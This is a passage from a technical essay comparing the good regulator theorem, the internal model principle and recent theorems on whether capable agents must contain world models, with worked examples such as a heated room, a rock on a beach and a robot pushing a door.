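Suppose the weather's random departures from the daily cycle are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and +1 °C. The controller can learn the cycle but cannot predict the next departure, so h is one bit and the largest error is at least 1 °C. A controller that cancels the cycle and leaves the random part alone achieves this bound. If the departures lie between −0.1 and +0.1 °C, the bound falls to 0.1 °C. As the disturbance becomes exactly predictable from the past, h tends to minus infinity and the bound tends to zero. Conant and Ashby's objection is correct for the random part of the weather but not for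 the cycle.

Conant's *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes* (1969) describes error-controlled regulators as coding devices that take advantage of constraints in the input sequence. A constraint is a regularity that rules some sequences out, and a perfect 24-hour cycle rules out nearly all of them. The 1970 paper states that error control can only partly succeed, and makes no exception for a disturbance this regular.

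The two results also measure performance over different periods. Francis and Wonham require only that the error tend to zero, so they don't penalize the controller for the week it takes to settle. Conant and Ashby measure the entropy of outcomes, so error feedback scores worse if those outcomes include that week. This difference hardly matters for a system that runs for years, but early errors matter most for an animal that might freeze in the first hour.

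Cause-controlled regulation also assumes that the effect of each action is known and fixed, which is not true of the weakened heater. Conant and Ashby's verdict is therefore reasonable when an unpredictable disturbance acts on a well-understood system, but it should be reversed when a predictable disturbance acts on a system that drifts. A real house has both problems, so a sensible design uses an outside thermometer to handle sudden frosts and an integrator to handle worn door seals.

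The same issue limits Conant and Ashby's claim, made after their proof, that the theorem applies equally well when the regulator receives its information about the disturbance through the system. The proof lets the regulator choose any action for each present state, but in random weather an error-driven controller learns each hour's temperature too late to use it. The theorem still correctly describes the best regulator with access to the state, but nobody can build that regulator from the error alone.

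### Whether the principle is a special case of the theorem

The internal model principle is commonly summarized as the good regulator theorem restricted to differential equations, which is mathematically wrong. Virgo and colleagues write more loosely that control theory took up Conant and Ashby's idea under the name of the principle, which may be fair as history.

The restriction to differential equations is the easiest part to correct, because Wonham's 1976 version, for abstract automata, contains none.

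More importantly, the internal model principle does not follow from the good regulator theorem, as a special case would have to. Both results apply to the heated room, but the theorem yields only a function from the outside temperature to the heater's output. It does not imply that the regulator contains an integrator or an oscillator, and the memoryless regulator has neither. The results differ because the principle also assumes that the weather follows a law, that the controller sees only the error, and that the heater may change.

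The good regulator theorem is not a special case of the internal model principle either, because it also applies to random weather, which has no law for a controller to copy. The two results overlap when an exosystem with a fixed law drives a stable linear loop and the error goes to zero. In that case, the principle's equations make the required input a function of the exosystem's state, which is the kind of mapping the good regulator theorem describes. The principle also requires a law of motion inside the controller.

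Ruffini makes a broader version of the special-case claim. Ruffini replaces entropy with the length of the shortest program that reproduces the record of outcomes, and calls a regulator good if that program is shorter with the regulator on than with it off. Ruffini's theorem is that the more bits the regulator saves, the less probable it is that the regulator and the world share little information. Ruffini describes both this framework and Conant and Ashby's original theorem as more general than the internal model principle, and says the principle reappears as a special case when the aim is exact regulation.

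The heated room is a counterexample to the special-case claim. With the heater at constant power and no noise, the temperature record is a sine wave, which a few lines of code can reproduce for any number of days. Even perfect regulation can therefore save only a few bits, so Δ is small and Ruffini's theorem implies almost nothing about the controller. The internal model principle, however, requires the controller to contain an exact 24-hour oscillator. Ruffini warns that Δ will be small when the unregulated record is already simple, and elsewhere calls the two approaches "complementary and distinct", which is more accurate than calling one a special case of the other.

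### Structure and correlation

Ruffini also contrasts the "structural necessity" that the principle establishes with a merely informational link between regulator and world. At fixed parameters, the set-theoretic principle establishes a correlation, as the 1970 theorem does, so this contrast doesn't distinguish the two results in that case.

A controller could store the 24 hourly outputs suited to a heater of nominal strength and step through them in order. It would use the error only to find its place, by inferring the outside temperature and moving to the hour after the one with that temperature. If two hours fit, it would pick the one when the air is warming, so it may not get into step until the next warming period. With b = 1, this controller satisfies all four of Wonham's assumptions. As the theorem implies, its 24 states match the 24 hours of the day and advance with them.

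This is more than the 1970 theorem provides, because the match extends over time and concerns the controller's internal state. But it still establishes only which states occur together once the system has settled. In a related result, Baltieri and colleagues show that one can interpret a controller satisfying the principle as holding beliefs about a hidden state and updating them. These beliefs change in step with the hidden state, but the updating is degenerate because it doesn't depend on what the controller observes. They also stress that by "model" they mean a map between two systems, drawn by someone describing them from outside, and not a mechanism within either.

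If the heater weakens to 0.9, the room becomes too cold. The controller with the stored outputs responds as if it had the wrong hour. It switches to another hour, whose stored output is also wrong, and never regulates the room properly. The correlation was guaranteed only for the original heater. The integrator and oscillator keep working because the size of their outputs can change while their law stays the same.

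The robustness requirement extends the match to changed circumstances. In the linear theorem, the same controller has to follow the cycle for every nearby value of the heater strength b, and for every size and starting point of the disturbance. The translation from the weather's state to the controller's state depends on b, but both states continue to evolve by the same law. In his set-theoretic version, Wonham describes a small perturbation of the exosystem as only shifting its current state onto a neighbouring trajectory of the same dynamics.

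The word "structural" therefore conflates two differences between the results. First, the internal model principle constrains the controller's internal law, even without robustness, while the good regulator theorem constrains only its actions. Second, the robust version of the principle covers plants other than the one the controller is regulating. Neither of these extends to a change in the law of the weather, so a controller that has passed every test on a 24-hour cycle may still fail on a 20-hour one.

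## Whether a matching state is enough to count as a model

The good regulator theorem matches a regulator's actions to the states of the system, and the internal model principle matches a controller's states to those of the exosystem. Thobani argues that neither match is enough for a model. This is a triviality argument, which shows that a proposed definition also covers things nobody would want it to cover. One can respond by rejecting the definition, giving up the concept, or accepting that the concept applies far more widely than people thought. Thobani rejects the definition, arguing that a stricter one is available.

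### A putter, a bicycle, a rock and two clocks

Suppose a golfer has to putt a ball into a hole whose position varies. The ground slopes so that the ball rolls in whatever the angle of the putter, and the golfer always keeps the putter at 63 degrees. As with the dial whose outcome never changes, the entropy of the outcome is zero and a constant action counts as a function of the state, so the putter meets the good regulator theorem's standard for a model of the hole.

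The internal model principle is harder to trivialise, because a constant controller cannot match a changing exosystem one to one. Thobani considers the set-theoretic version, in which the controller must follow a law of its own on the target set and have a different state for each state of the exosystem. The example is a bicycle with a suspension spring. The ground under the front wheel is the exosystem, the frame is the plant and the spring is the controller. The ground's state is its height and the change in height at the next step. This change halves at every step, and becomes zero at the step after it falls below 0.1. If the ground starts at height 0 and first rises by 4, its height goes to 4, 6, 7 and so on, and stays at 7.94 from the seventh step.

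Thobani counts the frame as well regulated when it is not moving up or down, and stipulates that this happens exactly when the ground is level. Thobani also stipulates that each height gives a different spring length, so the spring has a different state for every state of the ground. (On level ground, a real spring's length depends on the load, not on the height of the road.) The spring's length stays the same on level ground, so it follows a law of its own there. The spring therefore meets both criteria, even though it only responds to the ground pressing on it.

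One could amend the principle to forbid the exosystem from affecting the controller while regulation is perfect. This excludes the spring, but Thobani responds with the example of a rock on a beach. A wave arrives every hour, alternately high and low. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. No later wave moves the rock. The rock is also radioactive, and its steady decay makes it a clock. Its state consists of the hour, counted from zero, and its location. If the rock is on the beach, waves are high in even hours and low in odd hours. If it is on the seabed, the reverse is true.

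We can sort the rock's states into two groups, those that occur with a high wave and those that occur with a low wave. The rock then alternates between the groups exactly as the waves alternate, although the waves haven't affected it since the first hour. The same method works for any exosystem with a fixed law. A clock that never repeats and a record of the exosystem's initial state together determine the exosystem's present state, so we can always group the combined states of the clock and record to match.

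Harwood makes a related point with two clocks in different towns. If both show the right time, their hands match at every moment, and each clock counts as a model of the other. But if someone moves the hands of one clock or breaks it, the other is unaffected.

### Prediction, use and running without input

According to Thobani, the problem is that the rock does not use the match. An agent can use a genuine model's variables to predict the target's variables, and can act on those predictions.

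Thobani doubts that a person could use the rock to predict the waves, because the clock has infinitely many states, and the states in a group may have nothing in common except the wave they go with. But if the waves alternate, the person can predict them by checking only whether the hour is even and where the rock is. The fact that the waves alternate is already contained in this rule for reading the rock, and the rock itself fits any pattern. If the waves followed a three-hour pattern instead, and the first wave left the rock in one of three places, one could group the hours in threes and the rock would match those waves just as well.

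We can't regroup states freely once a system uses them to produce its output. In the heated room with a daily cycle, the controller's oscillator drives the heater directly, so the wiring fixes which state produces which output, whatever the weather does. A 24-hour oscillator therefore fails if the weather follows a 20-hour cycle. The rock can't fail in this way because its states don't control anything.

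Thobani also considers decouplability, the ability to run without input from the thing modelled. The idea comes from the philosopher Rick Grush, and Paweł Gładziejewski calls it detachability. This criterion excludes the spring, which has information about the ground only while the ground pushes on it, and the memoryless regulator in the heated room, which needs a new reading of the outside temperature for every output. But the rock and the clocks meet it, so decouplability cannot replace use as a criterion.

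Requiring decouplability may also be too strict. Thobani points out that a controller with error feedback is never completely decoupled, because any new error would reach it, and thinks a weaker degree of independence may be enough. Baltieri and colleagues link decouplability to Wonham's condition that the controller runs on its own while the system is on target. The controller with the oscillator meets that condition and also uses its states. If someone cuts the thermometer's wire after the room has settled, so that the controller receives a constant zero, the controller keeps cancelling the daily cycle as long as the weather follows that cycle.

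### Whether the examples regulate anything

None of the systems in Thobani's examples contributes to its own success. The ball goes in at any angle. The frame comes to rest because the ground flattens out, and it would do the same with a rigid fork. The rock has no target, so Wonham's assumption of perfect regulation applies only if every state counts as good, in which case anything regulates perfectly.

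Adding only the condition that some other controller would have failed is too weak. Suppose a cellar needs a constant 1,000 watts, which a heater with a clock bolted to it supplies. The cellar would go cold without the heater, so the regulation is real. Let the exosystem be the cycle of day and night, which does not affect the cellar. The heater and clock together have a different state for each hour and follow a law of their own, so they match the exosystem. But the match is entirely due to the clock, which has no effect on the cellar.

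Wonham's assumptions, read strictly, exclude this case. Internal stability requires the system to settle into the matched states from every starting point. If the clock starts an hour slow but the temperature is right, the controller receives no input and the clock stays an hour slow forever, so the assumption fails. It fails in the same way if someone carries the rock from the beach to the seabed or moves the hands of one of Harwood's clocks.

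Thobani's version of internal stability requires only that the exosystem's state determine the states of the controller and plant. It does not require them to return to those states from other starting points. The examples meet this weaker requirement because their lists of possible states leave out the mismatched combinations. Baltieri and colleagues instead allow every combination of exosystem, plant and controller states, and then even the spring cannot satisfy both internal stability and error feedback. If someone compresses it on level ground, where the target is met by stipulation, it either stays at the wrong length, which violates internal stability, or springs back, which violates error feedback.

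When every combination is allowed, the controller's state must affect the error. Suppose the exosystem repeats a cycle, the system has settled, and the controller is then moved into the state that belongs to a different point in the cycle, with everything else unchanged. The error is still zero at that moment. If it remained zero, the controller would receive no input and would stay out of step forever, which would contradict internal stability. So an error must appear and bring the controller back into step.

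A wrong internal state therefore leads to a wrong outcome, and a shift in the exosystem eventually changes the internal state. The requirement that a system use its model involves these two causal links. Thobani is right that the theorem's conclusion doesn't mention use, but in this case the assumptions already include it. Those assumptions are strict, though, and a heater can regulate perfectly without meeting them, as in the weekday counter example.

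The linear theorem fits the examples even less well, because it requires robustness and concerns errors that persist unless the controller removes them. Thobani chose the version in Wonham (2018) because it is the most general, but Wonham set robustness aside in that version as "largely a matter of technology".

The spring in a car's suspension acts like proportional feedback. If a passenger weighing 800 newtons gets in, a spring with a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per metre leaves the car 4 cm too low, and a spring twice as stiff leaves it 2 cm too low. By contrast, an air suspension with a levelling valve lets air in while the car is too low and lets it out while the car is too high, so the car returns to its original height even if the air flows somewhat faster or slower than the designer expected. The amount of air is the integrator that the theorem requires, and the air also holds the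 car up.

The rock would first have to act on something. If it were connected to a sluice gate that should close when waves are high, the connection would determine how the rock's states are read. For the regulation to be robust, feedback from the gate's errors would also have to correct the clock whenever it drifted. The rock would then be part of a controller that uses its states.

Thobani's criticism of the good regulator theorem therefore stands. Only a narrower complaint applies to the linear internal model principle, which is that people who cite these results often want more than a copy of the exosystem that the controller uses. Thobani's examples include the psychologist Martin Seligman and colleagues, who in 2013 cited the good regulator theorem to show that the brain needs a model, by which they meant something that can simulate possible futures. A controller cannot use the principle's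 model to compare the consequences of different actions, because the model copies only the exosystem, which by definition no action affects.

### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

By contrast, three papers from 2025 use a permissive notion of model. Virgo and colleagues change what it means to have a model and prove that, in this new sense, every good regulator has one, including the needlessly complicated regulators that Conant and Ashby had to exclude.

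In this set-up, an agent's internal state determines its action, and its next state depends on its present state and a sensor reading. The environment's present state and the action determine the environment's next state and the reading. Some combinations of agent and environment states count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set R of good combinations that the system never leaves once inside.

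An observer can use R to attribute beliefs to the agent. When the agent is in state x, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states

ψ(x) = {y : the combination (x, y) is in R}.

These beliefs must change as a careful reasoner's would. The reasoner works out what the action leads to from each environment state that seemed possible, then discards the results that do not fit the new reading. Virgo and colleagues also let the agent forget, so the new belief may include extra possibilities but must not omit any the reasoner would keep.

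The proof is short. If y is in ψ(x), then (x, y) is in R. The system never leaves R, so the next pair is in R too. The environment's next state is therefore one that the agent, in its next state, considers possible. The argument also works in reverse, so consistent beliefs of this kind exist exactly when the system never leaves R.

This gives a model even to the on/off thermostat, which neither of the older results covered. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat turns the heating off when it reads 21 °C or more, turns it on at 19 °C or less, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If the target is 19 to 21 °C, R can consist of four combinations: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. An observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 °C, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or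 21 °C. When the heating is on and the reading reaches 21 °C, the thermostat turns the heating off, and the new belief includes the true temperature.

If the household now accepts anything from 15 to 25 °C, the same R still works, but so does a much larger one, in which "on" means 15 to 24 °C and "off" means 16 to 25 °C. Under the larger R, the same thermostat has much vaguer beliefs. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that the observer decides what to treat as the agent, what its goal is and which R to use. They hold that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system, but that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system.

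Virgo and colleagues give a doorstop as their extreme case. It has a single state, so the belief attributed to it is always that the environment is somewhere in R, whatever it "senses". They call this model trivial and contrast it with that of a detective, whose beliefs narrow with each clue. They expect most systems of interest to lie between the two, but do not yet offer a way to measure where. Unlike Conant and Ashby, they do not conclude that a designer must begin by building a model. The theorem is sound, but it also covers doorstops, so if a brain or a neural network regulates well, we can conclude only that some interpretation exists, possibly a trivial one.

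### Filtering that ignores observations

Baltieri and colleagues ask how the internal model principle's notion of model relates to Bayesian filtering, a method for tracking a hidden state that changes over time. A filter predicts the next state from its current beliefs and corrects the prediction with each new observation. A belief here is a set of possibilities without probabilities, as in the theorem about doorstops and detectives.

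The principle provides a map from states of the world to states of the controller. Baltieri and colleagues invert this map, so that each controller state stands for the set of world states that map to it. Suppose a timer runs a pump at night and in the afternoon and stops it in the morning and evening, so it alternates between on and off through the day. "On" stands for the belief that it is night or afternoon, and "off" for the belief that it is morning or evening.

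Baltieri and colleagues prove that every such model amounts to a Bayesian filter, and the timer example shows why its updates ignore observations. If the timer is on and somebody reports that it is night, an ordinary filter would predict that morning comes next. The timer instead switches to "off", which still stands for either morning or evening. To make this consistent, they attribute to the timer a less precise version of the day's law, under which night may lead to either morning or evening, because "off" represents both. Under that law, the report doesn't help predict what comes next, so ignoring it is correct.

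The beliefs also never overlap, because each state of the world maps to only one state of the controller. The thermostat in the earlier example has beliefs that overlap at 20 °C and change with its readings, so its model is not of this kind.

Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the principle's definition of a model is too restrictive from a Bayesian point of view, while Thobani finds essentially the same definition too permissive. They can both be right, because the definition includes clocks that affect nothing and excludes agents that learn about the world by observing it, which most people have in mind when they talk about world models.

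### Shared information between programs

Ruffini treats the world W and the regulator R as two computer programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. The information that the two programs share is

M = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R),

the number of bits saved by describing them together. Ruffini says that R contains a model of W if M is greater than zero, apart from a small allowance. If the regulator shortens the description of the outcome record x by Δ bits, Ruffini's theorem bounds the probability of each pair given x:

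P(W, R | x) ≤ C · 2^M · 2^(−Δ),

where C depends on the programming language but not on the programs.

The derivation assigns a program of length n the prior probability 2^(−n). Given the record x, the probability of a pair (W, R) is then 2^(K(x) − K(W, R)), up to a constant factor. The world produces the unregulated record on its own, so K(W) must be at least as large as that record's complexity, up to a constant. Substituting this inequality and the definition of M gives the bound.

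For Δ = 20 and M = 5, the bound is C · 2^(−15), or C/32,768. So if the regulator saves 20 bits, any particular pair that shares only 5 bits is improbable unless C is in the tens of thousands.

Ruffini then moves from single pairs to all pairs with little shared information taken together, but the proof does not justify this step. He states that the probability that M is at most Δ − k is no more than C′ · 2^(−k), where C′ is another constant. With Δ = 20 and k = 15, the regulator would be very unlikely to share 5 bits or fewer with the world. That conclusion requires showing that there are few such pairs, and the proof does not count them. If 32,768 pairs each have a probability of C/32,768, their total probability is C.

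A supporting theorem in Ruffini's appendix has the same gap. It is supposed to show that long programs are improbable explanations of a simple record x. The number of programs of length b that print x can grow in proportion to 2^b, while the prior probability of each is 2^(−b). The two factors cancel, so the premises give a constant bound, not the exponential decay Ruffini states.

A counterexample shows that the claim about all pairs is false. Let the world store a random string of N bits. It prints the string if the regulator's first signal is 0, as it is when the regulator is off, and prints N zeros if the signal is 1. A regulator that always sends 1 saves about N bits, but its program is so short that it cannot share more than a few bits of information with any world. When N is 20, there are about a million such worlds, one for each string, and each has a probability of roughly a constant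 times one in a million. Their combined probability is therefore roughly that constant. It is no smaller for strings of a million bits, where Δ is about a million, because the number of worlds grows as fast as the probability of each falls.

Ruffini includes a similar world in an appendix and grants that a regulator can simplify a record by chance while sharing almost no information with the world. The appendix also describes a case where this is improbable. If every different sequence of regulator signals produces a different record, and the signals are random and independent of the world, the probability of saving at least Δ bits is at most 2^(1−Δ), or about one in 524,000 for 20 bits. The world with the stored string doesn't meet the first condition, because half of all signal sequences produce the same row of zeros. Inferring shared information from a large Δ therefore requires knowing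 something about how the regulator's signals affect the world.

Ruffini repeated the general claim when the journal *Entropy* published the paper in February 2026. *Pattern, Persist! Algorithmic Information Conservation and the Thermodynamics of Agency* (2026) later relied on that claim, using the theorem to argue that the regulator behind any persistent pattern carries a model of what it regulates.

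Even a large M is a weak sign of a model. M compares the two programs as written, not their changing states, so it does not measure whether the regulator tracks what is happening. A boiler and a thermostat that both store the same random 100-digit batch number share about 332 bits, but these bits do not help the thermostat control the boiler.

### The four demands

For each sense of "model", the table shows which of the opening section's requirements for a structured world model a system must meet if it has a model in that sense. The row for the set-theoretic principle assumes that the exosystem repeats and that every combination of states is allowed.

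| Notion of model | Information about the world's state | Evolves as the world does | Matching parts | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good regulator theorem's mapping | Not guaranteed | No | No | No |
| Set-theoretic principle, all four assumptions | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Linear principle | Yes, as far as it affects the required input | Yes | No | Yes |
| Thobani's proposal | Yes | Yes, if it predicts changes | For the predicted variables | Yes, in guiding action |
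| Virgo and colleagues' beliefs | Not guaranteed | Yes, but may lose detail | No | Only as the observer interprets it |
| Baltieri and colleagues' map between systems | Not guaranteed | Yes | No | No |
| Ruffini's shared information | No, only about its program | No | No | No |

None of the theorems guarantees matching parts. The linear controller for the daily cycle seems to have separate parts, an integrator p and an oscillator with states q and r, but an engineer could rebuild it to store p + q, p − q and p + r instead, and adjust the wiring so that its output is the same at every moment. No single stored number would then correspond to the average load or to the daily swing. The two designs cannot be told apart by their input and output at one task, so proving that a system has separate parts for separate features of the world would require premises about more than its success at that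 task.

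## Theorems that derive a model from success at many tasks

Since 2021, several researchers have added such premises. They study what a system must have learned if it does well at many tasks or in many versions of the world.

### A summary made before the task is known

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth also proves a replacement for the 1970 result. In the new theorem, the regulator first receives X, which carries information about the system's state S, and keeps only a summary M of X. It then receives Y, which sets the task, and chooses its action from M and Y alone.

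Wentworth proves that M is equivalent to the Bayesian posterior, the probability of each state given X, in the sense that two values of X lead to the same M exactly when they give the same posterior. This requires the regulator to maximise expected utility, and M to carry as little information as possible without lowering that utility. The tasks must also be varied enough that any two different posteriors have different best actions in at least one task. To keep the proof short, Wentworth assumes that only one strategy is optimal, where a strategy gives an action for every possible task.

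For a given X, the expected utility of a strategy depends on X only through the posterior, so two values of X with the same posterior have the same best strategy. The tasks are rich enough that different posteriors have different best strategies. The regulator has to choose its strategy using M, so M must take different values for different posteriors. Distinguishing values of X that share a posterior would add information to M that never affects an action, so the smallest M merges them.

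Suppose an instrument gives one of four equally likely readings of the door seal in the heated room. The probability that the seal is worn is 20% after either of the first two readings, 50% after the third and 90% after the fourth. The regulator later learns the price of a new seal and decides whether to buy it. Replacing a worn seal is worth 1 and replacing a sound one is worth nothing, so the regulator should buy when the probability that the seal is worn exceeds the price.

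If the price can be 0.3 or 0.7, the best strategy is never to buy after the first two readings, to buy only at 0.3 after the third, and to buy at either price after the fourth. M needs three values, one for each posterior, and keeps 1.5 of the reading's two bits. But if the price is always 0.3, the best strategy is to buy after both the third and fourth readings, so M needs only two values and no longer separates a 50% probability from a 90% one.

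A reader of Wentworth's post objected to the claim that M stores exactly the posterior, because different systems can lead to the same M. The three values of M could be the labels A, B and C, which would work equally well if the three posteriors were 10%, 60% and 80%. Only the rest of the regulator, which turns labels and prices into decisions, connects C with a high probability of wear. The posterior's content is therefore partly in M and partly in the rule that uses M.

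Another reader thought the result was important but "probably" fairly trivial as mathematics. A third called it an obvious corollary of the fact that probabilities are the smallest complete summary of evidence about an outcome, and reported that an engineering teacher had also dismissed the internal model principle as trivial. The proof is simple, and its most important step comes from the richness condition. Wonham's detectability condition has a similar function in the set-theoretic principle, but it concerns the controller's internal states. Because richness concerns only the tasks, an investigator can check it without looking inside the regulator.

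Unlike the 1970 theorem, Wentworth's places a model inside the regulator, by assuming that all the information from X must pass through a bottleneck. Readers proposed applying this to a neural network, with the training data as X, the trained weights as M and each new input as Y. Wentworth expected this to work for most architectures, given a careful set-up. The theorem would then describe only networks whose weights hold no more information than they need. It also doesn't specify how M changes over time, so M need not change as the world does.

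### Agents that cope with a changed world

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, varied the world instead of the task. A causal model records which variables influence which, so it can predict the effects of intervening on one of them. They proved that if an agent has low regret, meaning it does nearly as well as possible, across a rich enough set of such interventions, its choices determine an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. If the choices are optimal, the model is exact.

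Suppose an agent decides each evening whether to drain a house's outdoor pipes. It cannot see whether the roads are icy, but it can see whether the salt lorries are out. They go out on nearly every icy night and on few others, so the agent ordinarily needs to know only that ice and lorries go together. If a strike keeps the lorries in, an agent whose model has lorries causing ice would conclude that there is no ice and leave the pipes full. To choose well both with and without the strike, an agent must model ice as the cause of the lorries going out.

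Richens and colleagues point out that this takes more knowledge than pursuing many goals in a world where nobody interferes. To plan, an agent needs only the probabilities of each next state, given the present state and its action. Ice and lorries are both parts of the present state, and these probabilities are nearly always compatible with influence in either direction between them.

The agent in the 2024 theorem knows which intervention has taken place. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) describes this agent as a mapping from a known environment label to a policy. The paper's own theorem, discussed below, removes the label.

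### Recovering probabilities from choices

The 2025 theorem of Richens and colleagues covers an agent given different goals in the same world. The world has finitely many states, and the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action, in a way that never changes. Every state can be reached from every other, the agent has at least two actions, and it always sees the true state.

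A basic goal specifies states or actions that the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually. Basic goals can form a chain, which the agent must complete in order, and the length of the chain is the goal's depth. A goal may also offer several chains as alternatives. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n,

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × the highest probability any agent could reach.

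With a failure rate of 20%, an agent must succeed at least 40% of the time at a goal that the best possible agent achieves half the time. The theorem also assumes that the agent never chooses at random.

The proof gives an outside investigator a procedure for working out any transition probability from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot can push a heavy door, which opens with probability p and then swings shut. The investigator gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways: press a left button and then get at most k openings in ten pushes, or press a right button and then get more than k openings in ten pushes. The investigator needs to see only which button the robot presses, and repeats the test for different values of k.

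If p is 0.3, ten pushes produce at most two openings with probability 0.38 and at most three with probability 0.65. An optimal robot therefore presses right when k is 0, 1 or 2, and left when k is 3 or more. Dividing the switching point, 3, by the number of pushes, 10, gives an estimate of 0.3 for p. A robot with a failure rate of 50% may switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate falls between 0.2 and 0.4. If it switched earlier or later, its chance of success at some k would be less than half the best available.

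Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, because each push adds two basic goals (make the attempt, get the outcome) and the button adds one. For an agent with failure rate δ on all goals up to depth n, the error in the estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With 1,000 pushes and a failure rate of 50%, the error for the door is at most about 0.02. Even with a failure rate of 99%, 100,000 pushes reduce it to less than 0.015. The bound is less informative for rare events. If p is 0.001, an optimal agent tested with 1,000 pushes can still have an error as large as p, so the theorem does not guarantee that the agent has learned whether the event can happen.

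Agents that look only one step ahead are an exception. Suppose pushing opens the door with probability 0.9 and pulling with probability 0.5. A robot that must open the door at the next step should push. It should also push if the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01, so its choice shows which action is better but not how well either works. Richens and colleagues prove that even optimal choices on every one-step goal put no bound on any transition probability. Their proof uses a world in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities. The two-button goals avoid the problem because they make the robot compare the chance that the door opens with the chance that it stays shut.

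Nayebi also proves that even exact recovery of the transition probabilities cannot in general settle what would have happened under a different action. Suppose pushing and pulling each open the door half the time. When a push failed, a pull might have been certain to work or certain to fail, and the transition probabilities are the same in both cases.

### What the experiment tested

Richens and colleagues tried their method on a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training. They then recovered the transition probabilities with a simplified procedure that saw only the agents' choices. The mean errors for three amounts of training were:

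| Training steps | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 100 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The procedure still worked because their average failure rate was low.

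Richens and colleagues built agents that estimated the transition probabilities from experience and used those estimates to calculate their choices, so the experiment does not test whether an agent without a model would acquire one. The errors in the recovered probabilities also look like those in the agents' own estimates. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each combination of state and action about 100 times on average, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials is off by about 0.03 on average. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model the agent is already known to have, while adding little error.

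### Random choices and average scores

A robot could toss a coin to choose its button and then push the door as required. For every k, its chance of success would be at least half the best possible, but its choices would carry no information about p. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, therefore requires a failure rate below one half for agents that choose at random. The transition probabilities can then still be recovered, though with a larger error bound.

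Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals the agent must master. For agents that do not randomise, comparing a run of openings with a run of failures is enough. If a robot would rather try for one opening than four failures in a row, but would rather try for three failures in a row than one opening, then p lies between 0.276 and 0.318. For failure rates below one half, the error in m attempts shrinks as (log m)/m, which is faster than the 1/√m of the original bound.

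Longer runs are extremely unlikely, however. A hundred failures in a row have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ when p is 0.3, so no training run would include one. An agent that reliably ranks such goals has probably calculated with p, so assuming that it ranks them correctly is close to assuming that it has a model.

Nayebi replaces the requirement on every goal with a limit on average regret, which here means the average proportion by which the agent's success rate falls short of the best possible. This suits real agents better because they fail at some goals. But the guaranteed accuracy no longer improves without limit as the tests get longer. An agent that chooses the wrong button for 5% of the values of k can shift the estimate by 0.05, no matter how many pushes there are.

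Averaging is also a problem in large worlds. The theorem for fully observed worlds averages over every combination of state, action and next state, and in a world with 1,000 states the average transition probability is 0.001. An agent that knows nothing about this world and always bets on "at most k" has an average regret of only about 0.1%, so an average regret of 1% would not be evidence of a model. Nayebi excludes such cases in the results for partly hidden worlds by requiring each of the two bets to be clearly right in a minimum share of the tests.

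### Hidden states

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn when it cannot see the whole state of the world. Cifuentes shows that their result also holds for such an agent, even if every state looks the same to it. In the proof, an agent moving at random will eventually push the door as often as the goal requires, so it only has to press the right button first.

This works because the goals still refer to the true states. The robot can succeed without finding out that the door opened. If it never sees the door, it can learn p only if someone tells it which goals it has achieved. Cifuentes grants that the result can fail if goals refer to observations instead. When all states look alike, the best choices for such goals do not depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover the probabilities from those choices.

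Nayebi tests an agent with bets on future observations. Each test specifies a sequence of actions and a possible result, and the agent bets for or against that result before the actions take place. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but the result has a probability of at least 75% after one and at most 25% after the other. An agent whose memory is the same after both must make the same bet, which is wrong for one of them, so its regret averaged over the two is at least one third. An agent with low regret must therefore have memory that distinguishes such histories.

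Even perfect bets of this kind do not reveal the probabilities, because an agent should bet on a result whether its probability is 60% or 90%. Nayebi therefore adds tasks in which the agent chooses between betting on the result and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Ten lotteries with evenly spaced chances of winning recover the probabilities with a typical error of at most 0.05 if the agent has no regret, and 0.15 if its average regret is 1%. These tasks are questions about the future, so the theorem in effect shows that an agent that answers them well has the information needed to answer them. Nayebi acknowledges that no such theorem can prove that an agent makes distinctions its tasks never test.

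Yamin and colleagues consider ordinary rewards and an agent that does not know which of several environments it is in. Suppose two environments require different actions at the same place, and every nearly optimal policy passes through that place. They prove that if an agent does nearly as well in both environments as agents that know which one they are in, its memory on arrival must differ between the two environments. For example, if the agent's shortfall in each environment is 10% of the expected loss from acting wrongly there, someone reading its memory could identify the environment correctly at least 90% of the time.

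Their experiment uses a corridor that leads to a fork. The goal is at the end of the upper or lower arm, and in half the episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped without notice. After 5,000 training episodes, a network without memory reached the goal 19% of the time, and the best network with memory reached it 88% of the time. Yamin and colleagues then used a probe to tell from each network's internal activity whether the controls were swapped. When the agent first reached the fork, the probe's accuracy was at chance for all the networks. After the agent had tried one arm and come back, the accuracy was 97 to 100% for the networks with memory and still at chance for the one without.

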